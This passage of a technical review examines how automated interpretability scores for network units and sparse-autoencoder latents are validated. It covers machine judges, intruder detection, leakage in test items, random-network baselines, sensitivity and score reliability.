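Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and α controls how confident the judge is. The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) is the average of p over 20 such tasks for the same unit.

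Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong images and 0.3 to the weak ones, and q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.45. Then Δ₊ is 0.3, Δ₋ is −0.1, and the difference is 0.4. Zimmermann and colleagues set α to 0.16, so the printed formula gives a p of 0.52. With this α, the formula can't give more than about 0.65, because cosines only range from −1 to 1, but the paper reports scores of up to 0.99. They presumably divided by α instead of multiplying, which makes p 0.92 in this example.

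Zimmermann and colleagues compared the MIS with the human data from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. The correlation was 0.80 across individual units and 0.98 across the averages for whole networks. Even a perfect judge could not reach 1 for individual units, because each unit's human score is based on about 30 responses and is therefore noisy. They estimate the ceiling at 0.82, but this estimate is rough because their simulation treats the noisy human scores as the true ones.

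The follow-up experiment is more convincing than a correlation with existing data, which could partly reflect choices made after seeing those data. For both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, Zimmermann and colleagues computed the MIS for all the units that nobody had tested and picked the 42 highest and 42 lowest. Then 236 people did the two-alternative task on these units. They did significantly better on the high-scoring units than on random ones, and significantly worse on the low-scoring ones. But the selected units were extremes, with an average MIS of 0.99 in the high groups and about 0.6 in the low ones. The experiment shows that the MIS can identify very clear and very unclear units, but it doesn't show that the MIS can rank two ordinary ones.

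Zimmermann and colleagues used the score to rate more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which they estimate would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and more accurate image classifiers tended to score lower (r of about −0.5). They also tracked a ResNet-50 through training. Its units scored well above chance before training, and their scores rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data, then slowly declined.

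The untrained network's score isn't necessarily a mistake, because a random unit might respond to bluish pictures, and a person could learn to pick those out. But this score means a high MIS doesn't show that a unit represents anything the network learned.

### Intruder detection

Paulo and Belrose designed a comparable test for text. The judge sees five 32-token passages. Four activate the latent being tested, and the fifth, the intruder, activates only other latents. The judge has to identify the intruder, and random guessing would be right 20% of the time. A latent's score is the judge's accuracy over many such sets.

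The four activating passages come from one randomly chosen decile of the latent's activity, so the test covers weak responses as well as strong ones. The active tokens in these passages are highlighted, and about the same number of random tokens are highlighted in the intruder.

Paulo and Belrose tried this on 56 latents from sparse autoencoders trained on SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. The human raters found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% in the top deciles. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. So people can often see what activating passages have in common without a written description.

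The language models did the same task on the same latents. The table shows how closely each model's per-latent scores matched the human scores and the scores of the other large models (all except Llama 3.1 8B).

| Judge | Correlation with the human scores | Correlation with the other large judges |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.84 | 0.87–0.91 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 | 0.85–0.87 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 | 0.85–0.91 |
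| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | 0.85–0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.58–0.65 |

Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time, so a judge has to be fairly capable for the score to be useful.

In a variation on the test, all five passages activate the latent, but the intruder comes from a different activation decile. If the latent only registers whether a concept is present, no judge should find the intruder more often than by guessing. Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time when a very weak passage was hidden among very strong ones. When a strong passage was hidden among weak ones, the model did worse than guessing, at about 13%. The judge may rule out the strong passage first because it looks like the clearest case of whatever the weak ones share. If so, the result reflects the judge's strategy as well as the latent.

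### Example embedding scoring

A large language model is still an expensive judge. For a faster test, Paulo and Belrose use a small text encoder with 22 million parameters. They embed a set E⁺ of activating passages, a set E⁻ of non-activating ones, and one further passage of each kind, q⁺ and q⁻. Then they compute how much closer each of these is to its own set than to the other:

Δ₊ = average cos(q⁺, e) over E⁺ − average cos(q⁺, e) over E⁻

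Δ₋ = average cos(q⁻, e) over E⁻ − average cos(q⁻, e) over E⁺.

Apart from the sign of Δ₋, these are the quantities in the MIS, with a text encoder in place of DreamSim. Paulo and Belrose convert them into an AUROC, which here is the probability that a random activating passage leans more towards the activating set than a random non-activating passage does. A score of 0.5 means the encoder separates the two kinds of passage no better than chance.

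Most scores were not far above 0.5, and their correlation with the human intruder scores was only 0.48. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the encoder gives too little weight to the active tokens. For example, a latent that responds to the word "not" may activate on passages about cooking, tax law and football. Anyone who sees the highlighted words will spot the pattern, but an encoder that embeds each passage as a whole will place the passages far apart.

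Tests that use a description did better than this. Fuzzing correlated at 0.69 with the human intruder scores, and detection at 0.50. So scoring examples directly isn't automatically more accurate than going through a description. The intruder judge, at 0.84, had an advantage over all of these methods because it did exactly the same task as the humans.

The MIS correlates much more strongly with human scores than example embedding scoring does (0.80 against 0.48), although the two formulas are very similar. This may be partly because DreamSim learned from human judgments, and partly because the MIS compares a unit's most extreme images, whereas the text version covers every decile.

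### How good is the human evidence?

The human raters in the intruder study were Paulo and Belrose, who had designed the task and knew how sparse autoencoders behave. Someone new to the task might do worse, though this may not matter much, because experts did no better than lay people in the original two-alternative experiments on images. Still, a machine judge whose scores correlate with those of two researchers may not match the people who would use the explanations.

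The human scores are also noisy. Most latents had between 10 and 20 human trials. With 15 trials and a true accuracy of 65%, the standard error is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 15) ≈ 0.12,

or 12 points. A latent on which the human scored 65% could easily have a true accuracy of 50% or 80%. The large models had 100 trials per latent, so their scores are much more precise.

This could explain much of the gap in the table between the models' agreement with each other (0.85–0.91) and their agreement with the human (0.77–0.84). Suppose a model's true accuracy on each latent is identical to the human's, and these accuracies have a standard deviation of 20 points across latents. With 100 trials for the model and 15 for the human, their scores would still have a correlation of only about 0.85, or about 0.91 if the standard deviation were 25 points. Claude's 0.84 is close to the highest correlation we could expect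 under either assumption. With only 56 latents, though, a correlation of 0.84 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.74 to 0.90, so the ordering of the best judges may be due to chance.

Paulo and Belrose also compared two human raters on 40 latents, with three to five trials per latent. The raters' scores had a correlation of 0.87, which is surprisingly high for so few trials. With four trials per latent and a standard deviation of 25 points, two independent raters would reach only about 0.6. The two raters may have seen the same passages, in which case a confusing set would have lowered both scores. Claude's correlations with the two raters on these latents were 0.86 and 0.69, so its agreement with people could depend a lot on the rater.

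None of this is a reason to reject machine judges. The evidence for using them is good when comparing whole networks or autoencoders, where errors on individual units average out, but much weaker when deciding whether one particular latent makes sense to people.

### The judge has a representation too

The machine judge is itself a learned feature extractor, a deeper problem that would remain even with unlimited human data on these 56 latents. DreamSim matches a new picture to a unit's strongest images in its own latent space, so a high score shows that the unit and DreamSim group pictures in similar ways. The score doesn't directly measure how people group them, and how well it can substitute for human judgment depends on how closely DreamSim's representation matches people's for that unit.

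Suppose one unit responds to compression in the bird classifier that learned to recognise some species by the compression of the image file. To a person, the images that activate it most strongly would have nothing in common. A machine judge whose encoder ignores compression would agree with people and give the unit a low score, but a judge whose encoder had also learned to detect compression might give the same unit and examples a high score.

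In practice, changing the judge changes the scores. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated their comparison with two older measures of image similarity, LPIPS and DISTS. Across individual units, the correlation with human scores fell from 0.80 to about 0.50 with LPIPS and 0.70 with DISTS. Across whole networks, all three measures had a correlation of about 0.98 with the human averages. So a judge's scores can correlate closely with human averages for whole networks even if the judge is poor at rating single units.

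*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) shows that the level of a score can depend strongly on the encoder. It examines the MonoSemanticity Score, which embeds the images that activate a latent and averages the cosine similarity between them, giving more weight to strong activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which introduced the score, checked it by having people compare the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two neurons. The "clarity" measure in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) also uses embedded examples.

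Filus and Pokuciński computed the score with three encoders. CLIP always gave the highest scores, BLIP2 came next and DINOv3 gave the lowest. The average cosine similarity between two images followed the same order, at 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.07 in DINOv3. A score of 0.5 would therefore be about average for two images in CLIP but far above average in DINOv3.

Subtracting the encoder's average similarity might correct the level of the scores, but it wouldn't correct the order of the units. In one pair of latents from the DINOv3 autoencoder, the first latent's images showed islands and musical instruments, while the second's showed animals, textures, boats and food. The second set looks more mixed, yet its latent got the higher MonoSemanticity Score.

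Their own measure uses no outside encoder. It compares two images by dividing the number of the autoencoder's latents active on both by the number active on at least one. If latents 1, 2 and 3 are active on one image and latents 1, 2 and 4 on another, two of the four latents are active on both, so the similarity is 0.5. A latent's score is the average similarity between pairs of images that activate it.

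This removes the outside judge but evaluates the autoencoder using its own latents, so any error in how those latents represent images also affects the comparison. The measure also favours latents whose images have a lot else in common. A latent for bird wings scores well because its images usually show beaks and feathers too. One that responds to anything red would probably score badly, although people would find it easy to understand. Filus and Pokuciński validated the measure mainly against other automatic measures and by deleting latents from a classifier, not with human ratings.

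Checking that several judges agree helps only if their errors differ. Large language models learn from much of the same text, so the correlations of 0.85–0.91 between them could partly reflect shared biases. Paulo and Belrose have some evidence against one kind of shared error. Their human judge usually scored higher than the language model, which suggests that the models weren't finding obscure patterns that people can't see. This holds on average, but there could be exceptions among the millions of latents that no person will ever check.

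The same doubt applies to the finding that more accurate image classifiers have less interpretable units. Those units may be harder for people to understand, or they may respond to things that people can see but DreamSim represents poorly. The human data support the first explanation for the networks they cover, but only the machine judge has scored the other 826.

A machine judge that copied people perfectly would also copy their mistakes. A machine that groups pictures by whether they contain a dog would pass the two-alternative task for a unit that responds only to dogs' eyes, just as people do. Replacing people with a machine makes the test cheaper, but the test still measures the same thing.

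### A case where people have no intuition

Human scores can expose a judge's errors only if people can do the task. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applied intruder detection to latents from Boltz-1, a model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Each example was a stretch of 33 amino acids, with the ones that activated the latent highlighted. Few people could see what four such stretches have in common.

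The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also saw the protein's name and up to five nearby notes from SwissProt, a curated protein database. There were no human raters to compare it with. In an early pilot, every latent scored close to chance, which made Jedryszek and Crook suspect the set-up. They tested the judge on 20 latents, each known to respond to one type of amino acid. It scored 17%, slightly below chance, because the set-up limited its output to 16 tokens. With 512 tokens, it scored 97%. Without these controls, the pilot result would have looked like evidence that the latents were meaningless.

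They then tested 141 latents and counted one as interpretable if the judge found the intruder at least half the time. Only 17 passed. To find out what the judge was responding to, they compared it with a simple rule that picks the example whose mix of highlighted amino acids differs most from the others, based only on which amino acids are highlighted. Over 5,640 trials, the rule was right 36.3% of the time and the judge 34.3%. Of the 17 latents that passed with the judge, 16 also passed with the rule.

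In 150 trials, the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid happened to match that of the other examples. The judge found the intruder in only 15% of these, no better than guessing. It had apparently been checking whether the same amino acid was highlighted each time, and gave no sign of recognising the structure or function of that part of the protein. The instructions may have encouraged this by telling the judge to start with the simplest explanation, the identity of the amino acid. Jedryszek and Crook point out that amino acid identity is a legitimate pattern for a latent. But the score is not evidence of deeper biological understanding, and they recommend choosing intruders with matching amino acids.

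They also had the model describe each latent in a separate step and tested the descriptions against known biology. For example, a latent described as responding to zinc-binding sites should be active at the sites listed in SwissProt more often than chance would predict. They compared these sites only with other amino acids of the same type, so that amino acid type could not explain the result. Of the 16 passing latents whose descriptions named a testable context, 11 met this standard. One latent failed the intruder test, at 42%, but was about six times as active at zinc-binding sites as at comparable amino acids.

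The check isn't fully independent, because the describing model had seen some of the SwissProt notes. Removing the proteins it had seen didn't change any verdicts. A database contains only what biologists have already recorded, so Jedryszek and Crook note that a description of anything new would need other evidence, possibly from laboratory experiments.

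## What makes an automatic score unreliable?

The judge in the Boltz-1 experiment found intruders by checking which amino acids were highlighted, which was at least a real pattern in the examples. In some other tests, a simple rule can ignore both the description and the text and still score well by using patterns in how the software assembled the test items.

### Answers that leak from the test items

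Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues sparse-autoencoder latents, stores results from many fuzzing tests, in which a judge decides whether the marked tokens in a passage fit a description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* analyses 1,001 of these tests, covering 500 random latents from GPT-2 small.

Neuronpedia's software cuts each activating passage to 17 tokens around the latent's peak activation. The peak falls exactly on the central token in 91.3% of these passages, so that token is nearly always marked. In non-activating passages, the software chooses which tokens to mark and almost never chooses the central one.

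A rule that accepts a passage whenever its central token is marked, and ignores everything else, gets a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that served as judges got 0.838. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of activating passages accepted and the share of non-activating passages rejected, so guessing gets 0.5. A second rule uses only the number of marks, which averages 1.9 in activating passages and 3.6 in non-activating ones. It rejects every passage with the number of marks typical of that latent's non-activating passages, and gets 0.969.

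The paper also gives a limit on what any such rule can achieve. Let s be whatever the rule looks at, such as the number of marks, and let p₊(s) and p₋(s) be how often each value occurs in activating and non-activating passages. Then

balanced accuracy ≤ (1 + TV) / 2, where TV = ½ Σ |p₊(s) − p₋(s)|.

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For example:

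| Number of marks | Activating passages | Non-activating passages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| 2 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 3 | 10% | 60% | 50 points |

TV is half of 0.5 + 0 + 0.5, or 0.5, so the limit is 0.75. The best rule accepts only passages with one mark. It reaches the limit by accepting 60% of the activating passages and rejecting 90% of the others, which averages 75%. The counting rule's score of 0.969 requires a TV of at least 0.94 on Neuronpedia's items, which is almost complete separation.

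This evidence comes from a single-author preprint. Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens were marked, so the author reconstructed the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia used. If the marks in the non-activating passages were instead at random positions, the centre rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the language models would not be statistically significant (p = 0.16). The counting rule doesn't depend on the marks' positions.

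The judges also showed little sign of using the centre cue. In a smaller set of 50 latents, the cue pointed to the wrong answer on only 16 items per judge, so only those items could show whether a judge followed it. Eleven were activating passages with no mark at the centre, and the three judges accepted 9, 9 and 10 of them. The other five were non-activating passages with a central mark, and every judge rejected all five. It is less clear whether the judges used the number of marks, since they tended to score higher on latents where the counting rule also did well (rank correlations of about 0.3).

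A judge trained on such items has more opportunity to exploit them. The author trained a small model to predict which tokens in Neuronpedia's passages activate a latent. Without a description, it reached 83% of the score the same model achieved with one. The version given descriptions lost 63% of its score when tested on ordinary text with activation peaks in random places.

Other systems also have leaks. The current version of Delphi marks the token at position 24 in every non-activating passage but in only 4.3% of activating ones, so a rule that checks this token scores 0.978 on items built with Delphi's code. For each latent, the describing model has also already seen 10 of the 50 activating test passages. In OpenAI's simulation data, the five passages that activate a neuron most are listed first. Predicting activity on every token of those five and nowhere else gives a correlation of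 0.227, higher than GPT-4's 0.160. GPT-4 didn't see the order, so it couldn't have used this shortcut, but the comparison shows how much of the score comes from telling active passages from random ones, without locating the active tokens.

Cutting passages from ordinary text at random points fixes the problem of centred peaks. On such passages, the best fixed position gets a simulation score of only 0.015. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among set answers, scored 0.331 with the correct descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions shuffled between latents, so it must have been using the descriptions. For fuzzing, each non-activating passage could copy its mark positions from a randomly chosen activating one. This would make the two distributions of positions equal and limit any rule based on marks to 0.5 on average, but the author hasn't built or tested such items. Until then, reporting each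 score alongside that of the best rule that ignores the description would at least show how much a judge adds.

These leaks may inflate scores without changing which latents score highest. Across 49 latents, Jev's average score fell from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages to 0.331 on ordinary text, but the latents ranked fairly similarly on both (a rank correlation of 0.73). The two sets of passages also differed in length and in the share that activated the latent, so centring may not explain the whole fall.

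The paper doesn't test intruder detection, but highlighting could reveal the answer there too. In Paulo and Belrose's version, only the intruder's highlighted tokens are chosen at random. Keeping the number of highlighted tokens about equal mostly prevents a judge from finding the intruder by counting them. But real activations may cluster or fall on certain kinds of word, while random highlighting could land on "of" or on part of a surname. A judge could notice the odd highlighting without working out what the other four passages have in common. The highlighting can't always give the answer away, because people scored below 30% on one latent in seven.

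Two experiments could measure the effect. The first would replace every word with the same placeholder, leaving only the positions of the highlights, so any accuracy above 20% would come from those positions. The second would highlight the intruder's tokens that activate some other latent, so that all five passages have realistic highlighting. If accuracy fell, the random highlighting had probably been helping the judge.

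### Good scores for untrained networks

Even a test without leaks can give high scores to units that represent nothing the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained autoencoders on copies of these models with random parameters, which can't produce sensible text. A language model then described 100 latents from each autoencoder and took the fuzzing test.

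In the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained network and the random copies overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models, where random copies scored relatively low. As a further control, Heap and colleagues ran the trained network on noise, drawing a new random vector every time a token appeared. This brought the scores down to nearly chance, so the test can produce near-chance scores, but randomizing the parameters did not produce them.

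A network with random parameters assigns the word "papers" an arbitrary vector, but uses the same vector each time the word appears. Its later layers preserve enough of that information for the autoencoder to learn a latent that responds to "papers". Another latent from a random network responded to "Stark" in Starkville, in Tony Stark and in the company name Stark Raving Solutions. Such latents are easy to describe, although the network has learned nothing about either word.

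Heap and colleagues looked for the difference that the scores missed by measuring how a latent's activity is spread over different tokens. If pᵢ is token i's share of the activity, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A latent that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight different words has 3 bits. In the trained networks, entropy increased in later layers, while in the random ones it stayed low. Only the trained networks had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. Entropy alone doesn't measure quality, though, because the noise control had the highest entropy and the worst descriptions.

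An untrained extractor can score well, as a ResNet-50 did on the MIS, but this means only that its activating examples have something recognisable in common. If the examples are supposed to show what a network learned, we need to know how far the network's score exceeds that of a copy with random weights. Hanawa and colleagues' randomisation test applies similar reasoning to rankings of training cases. But equal scores don't show that the trained and random units are equally simple, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

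*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomizes parts of the autoencoder instead of the network. Its three baselines use fixed random values for either the directions that the latents represent or the pattern of when they are active.

| Test | Random baselines | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing (detecting a concept from a few latents) | 0.69 | 0.72 |
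| Causal editing (changing the model's output through latents) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

If guessing scores 0.5 on the interpretability test, as it does in fuzzing, the baselines achieve more than nine-tenths of the trained autoencoders' advantage over guessing. A high score doesn't show that the network learned a concept, because random networks also get high scores in one of the two studies. It also doesn't show that the autoencoder found the right units, because partly random autoencoders do almost as well as trained ones in the other study.

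### Similar inputs that leave the unit inactive

Suppose all the activating examples of a latent are harmful requests. A safety researcher might use the latent to find harmful requests in a model's conversations, but would miss most of them if the latent responds to only a small fraction. The researcher couldn't tell this from the activating examples, because they include only cases where the latent was active.

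Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test for this without a description. They show a language model 15 activating passages and ask for ten new ones of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. If a latent seems to respond to watermelons but only four of ten new watermelon passages activate it, its sensitivity is 0.4.

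They applied this to a sparse autoencoder with about a million latents, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 tested latents with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or below. The correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was only 0.24. The usual detection test easily misses this failure because its non-activating passages are mostly random. Hardly any of them mention watermelons, so a judge can tell them from the activating passages even if the latent doesn't activate on most mentions of watermelons.

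The new passages might have been poor imitations, so Tian and colleagues had people compare real activating passages with 62 that had failed to activate a latent. The raters called 79% of the passages that failed "indistinguishable" from the real ones, versus 83% of real activating passages included as a control.

Ten passages per latent is a small sample. A latent with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 23 lowest, since the same latent would score 0.2 or less only about once in 600 tries. Tian and colleagues also excluded latents that were rarely active or that often stopped responding when the passages were shortened, which left 2,061 of the 10,000 they had drawn. They acknowledge that this may favour simpler latents.

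Larger autoencoders had lower average sensitivity in all seven designs compared. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k highest-scoring latents for each input and set the rest to zero. They paraphrased texts and checked whether the latents active on the original were still active on the paraphrase.

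Among rare latents, active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, sensitivity fell from 0.650 to 0.585 as the autoencoder grew from 3,072 to 12,288 latents. But k also increased, and when Huang and colleagues varied the two separately, they found that the increase in k caused the drop.

| Setting | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| k (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Number of latents (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

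Keeping more latents makes them less reliable because the extra places go to latents with low, nearly equal scores. If the last latent kept scores 2.01 and the first one dropped scores 2.00, a slight change in wording can reverse their order. Latents closest to the cutoff became inactive on the paraphrase 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. Yet a larger k made the autoencoder reconstruct the network's activations more accurately, so someone choosing k by reconstruction error would pick the setting with the least reliable rare latents.

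Huang and colleagues added a training objective that keeps a latent ranked above its closest competitors when the text is paraphrased, which raised the sensitivity of rare latents by 8.83 percentage points. They also note that some latents should respond to a particular word or grammatical form, so it is correct for these to become inactive on a paraphrase. Competition between latents may not explain low sensitivity in the Gemma autoencoders that Tian and colleagues studied, because these give each latent its own threshold. In that study, larger autoencoders were less sensitive, and allowing more latents to be active seemed to help slightly.

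The activating examples can also suggest the wrong pattern. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe patterns in BERT, an earlier language model from Google, that seemed consistent but turned out to be illusory. They attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's embeddings and partly to the narrow range of sentences in common text datasets, and they recommend running such experiments on several datasets. The vision latent that seemed to detect Brazil in one set of pictures and lamps in another is a similar case.

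### Scores that depend on the settings

Scores often change a lot from one dataset to another. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, 2026) scored the same latents repeatedly while varying one setting at a time: the dataset, the random draw of activating examples, the model that writes the description, or the description's wording. They used latents from Pythia-160M and from Apertus-8B, a larger open model, with Gemini Flash as the judge throughout.

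They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in the scores that comes from stable differences between latents:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within).

If latent A scores 0.9 and latent B scores 0.6 in both runs, the ICC is 1. If they swap scores in the second run, their average is still 0.75 in each run, but the ICC is no longer positive. By the paper's convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values from 0.75 are good. In the table, the first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

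| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Draw of activating examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

The second row is the most worrying, because a new random draw from the same text changes nothing about the latent. Scores might reasonably differ between kinds of text, for example when a latent that responds only to computer code is tested on Wikipedia. With simulation or detection, the ten best latents under one draw overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as two random selections of ten from 250 would, which is 0.4 latents on average.

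Van der Ben and colleagues call detection the most stable test and advise against relying on fuzzing alone, since even rewording a description changes fuzzing scores. But fuzzing was the least unreliable test under new draws, and it agreed better than detection with human intruder scores in Paulo and Belrose's study. Even a test with small errors can have a low ICC if nearly all latents are equally easy to describe, because the errors are then large relative to the real differences between latents.

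They conclude more broadly that comparisons between autoencoder designs may mostly reflect differences in how researchers ran the tests. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 59% of the variation in scores and the design of the autoencoder for less than 7%. Such comparisons can still be informative, because errors from random draws shrink when we average over latents. If a draw shifts each latent's score by about 0.2 at random, the average over 250 latents moves by only about 0.013. The text collection is a bigger problem because it can shift the average. Pythia's mean simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four collections, so readers comparing two papers that used different collections could easily mistake this gap for a difference between autoencoders.

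Van der Ben and colleagues propose repeating every evaluation with new draws and treating the results with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or the best latents overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. They also want papers to report the text collection, the sampling method, the number of draws and the model that writes the descriptions. Checking that descriptions are similar across runs is not enough, because they stayed similar even when the scores changed.

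Averaging several draws would make a single latent's score more reliable, but it could require many draws. By the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of an average, raising the ICC of detection on Pythia from 0.18 to 0.75 would take about 14 draws, and raising that of fuzzing from 0.35 to 0.75 would take about six. Simulation has an ICC of around zero, so the formula gives no number of draws that would be enough.

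### Finding the part at fault

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, present a visual tool for telling whether a latent or its description is to blame for a low score. Three systems describe each latent and three tests score each description, and a researcher looks at where they agree. DECODE sorts latents into five categories:

- *Well-explained*: the descriptions match the activating examples.
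- *Missed syntax*: the examples share a surface pattern, such as a prefix, that the descriptions leave out.
- *Missed context*: the descriptions leave out a shared topic or tone.
- *Noisy activation*: the examples have nothing coherent in common.
- *Incoherent splitting*: two latents divide one concept between them arbitrarily.

A latent that responds to "freind", "adress" and "recieve" probably detects spelling mistakes. If its description is "words about correspondence", the researcher should fix the description and keep the latent. If the examples have no clear pattern, a better description won't help.

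Incoherent splitting is the hardest problem to detect from scores. Suppose one latent responds to "algebra" and "integral" and another to "geometry" and "derivative". Both look like good mathematics latents and could get excellent scores, but neither covers mathematics, and the split between them has no meaningful basis. DECODE therefore has the researcher compare similar latents in pairs before looking at any descriptions.

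The researcher labels a small set of latents by hand, and a classifier extends the labels to the rest, 16,384 in Kim and colleagues' case study. Kim and colleagues use agreement in place of the correct answer, which nobody has. They add several tests because the describing models may share biases. But the tests also rely on language models, so a mistake common to all of them could still look like agreement.

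### When one direction dominates

Researchers also score sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reconstruct the network's activations, and often select latents by how much the network's predictions worsen without them. Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a few extremely large activations can distort both measures. In the middle layers of the models they studied, 70% to 99.9% of the variation in the activations lay along a single direction.

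Suppose one dominant direction accounts for 99% of the variation. An autoencoder that reconstructs this direction perfectly but misses 30% of the remaining variation misses only 0.3% of the total and scores 99.7%. In Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variation but missed 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction.

The effect on which latents are selected is subtler. An autoencoder can build the dominant direction in many ways. If the activation is (2, 0), two latents could contribute (1, 1) and (1, −1), or (1, 3) and (1, −3), because the second coordinates cancel. Each training run produces a different combination. If we delete the first latent of the first pair, only (1, −1) remains, so the second coordinate is −1 instead of 0. This change disturbs the network, which makes the deleted latent look important.

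Delisle and Tan retrained their autoencoders from a different random start. In five of their ten models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no match in the retrained autoencoder, compared with only 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Activating examples collected for the "most important" latents in these models would therefore mostly explain latents that depend on the random start.

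Their remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top latents that recurred in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In two Gemma models, most of the top latents already recurred without the correction. The remedy changes the rest of the autoencoder little, and only 44–68% of all latents recurred between runs.

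Large activations can also corrupt the examples themselves. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* reports that when its author recomputed GPT-2's latents without the special token that normally begins a text, the first real word took on the unusually large activation that token normally has. The recomputed values had a median correlation of 0.08 with Neuronpedia's. Restoring the token raised the correlation to 0.98.
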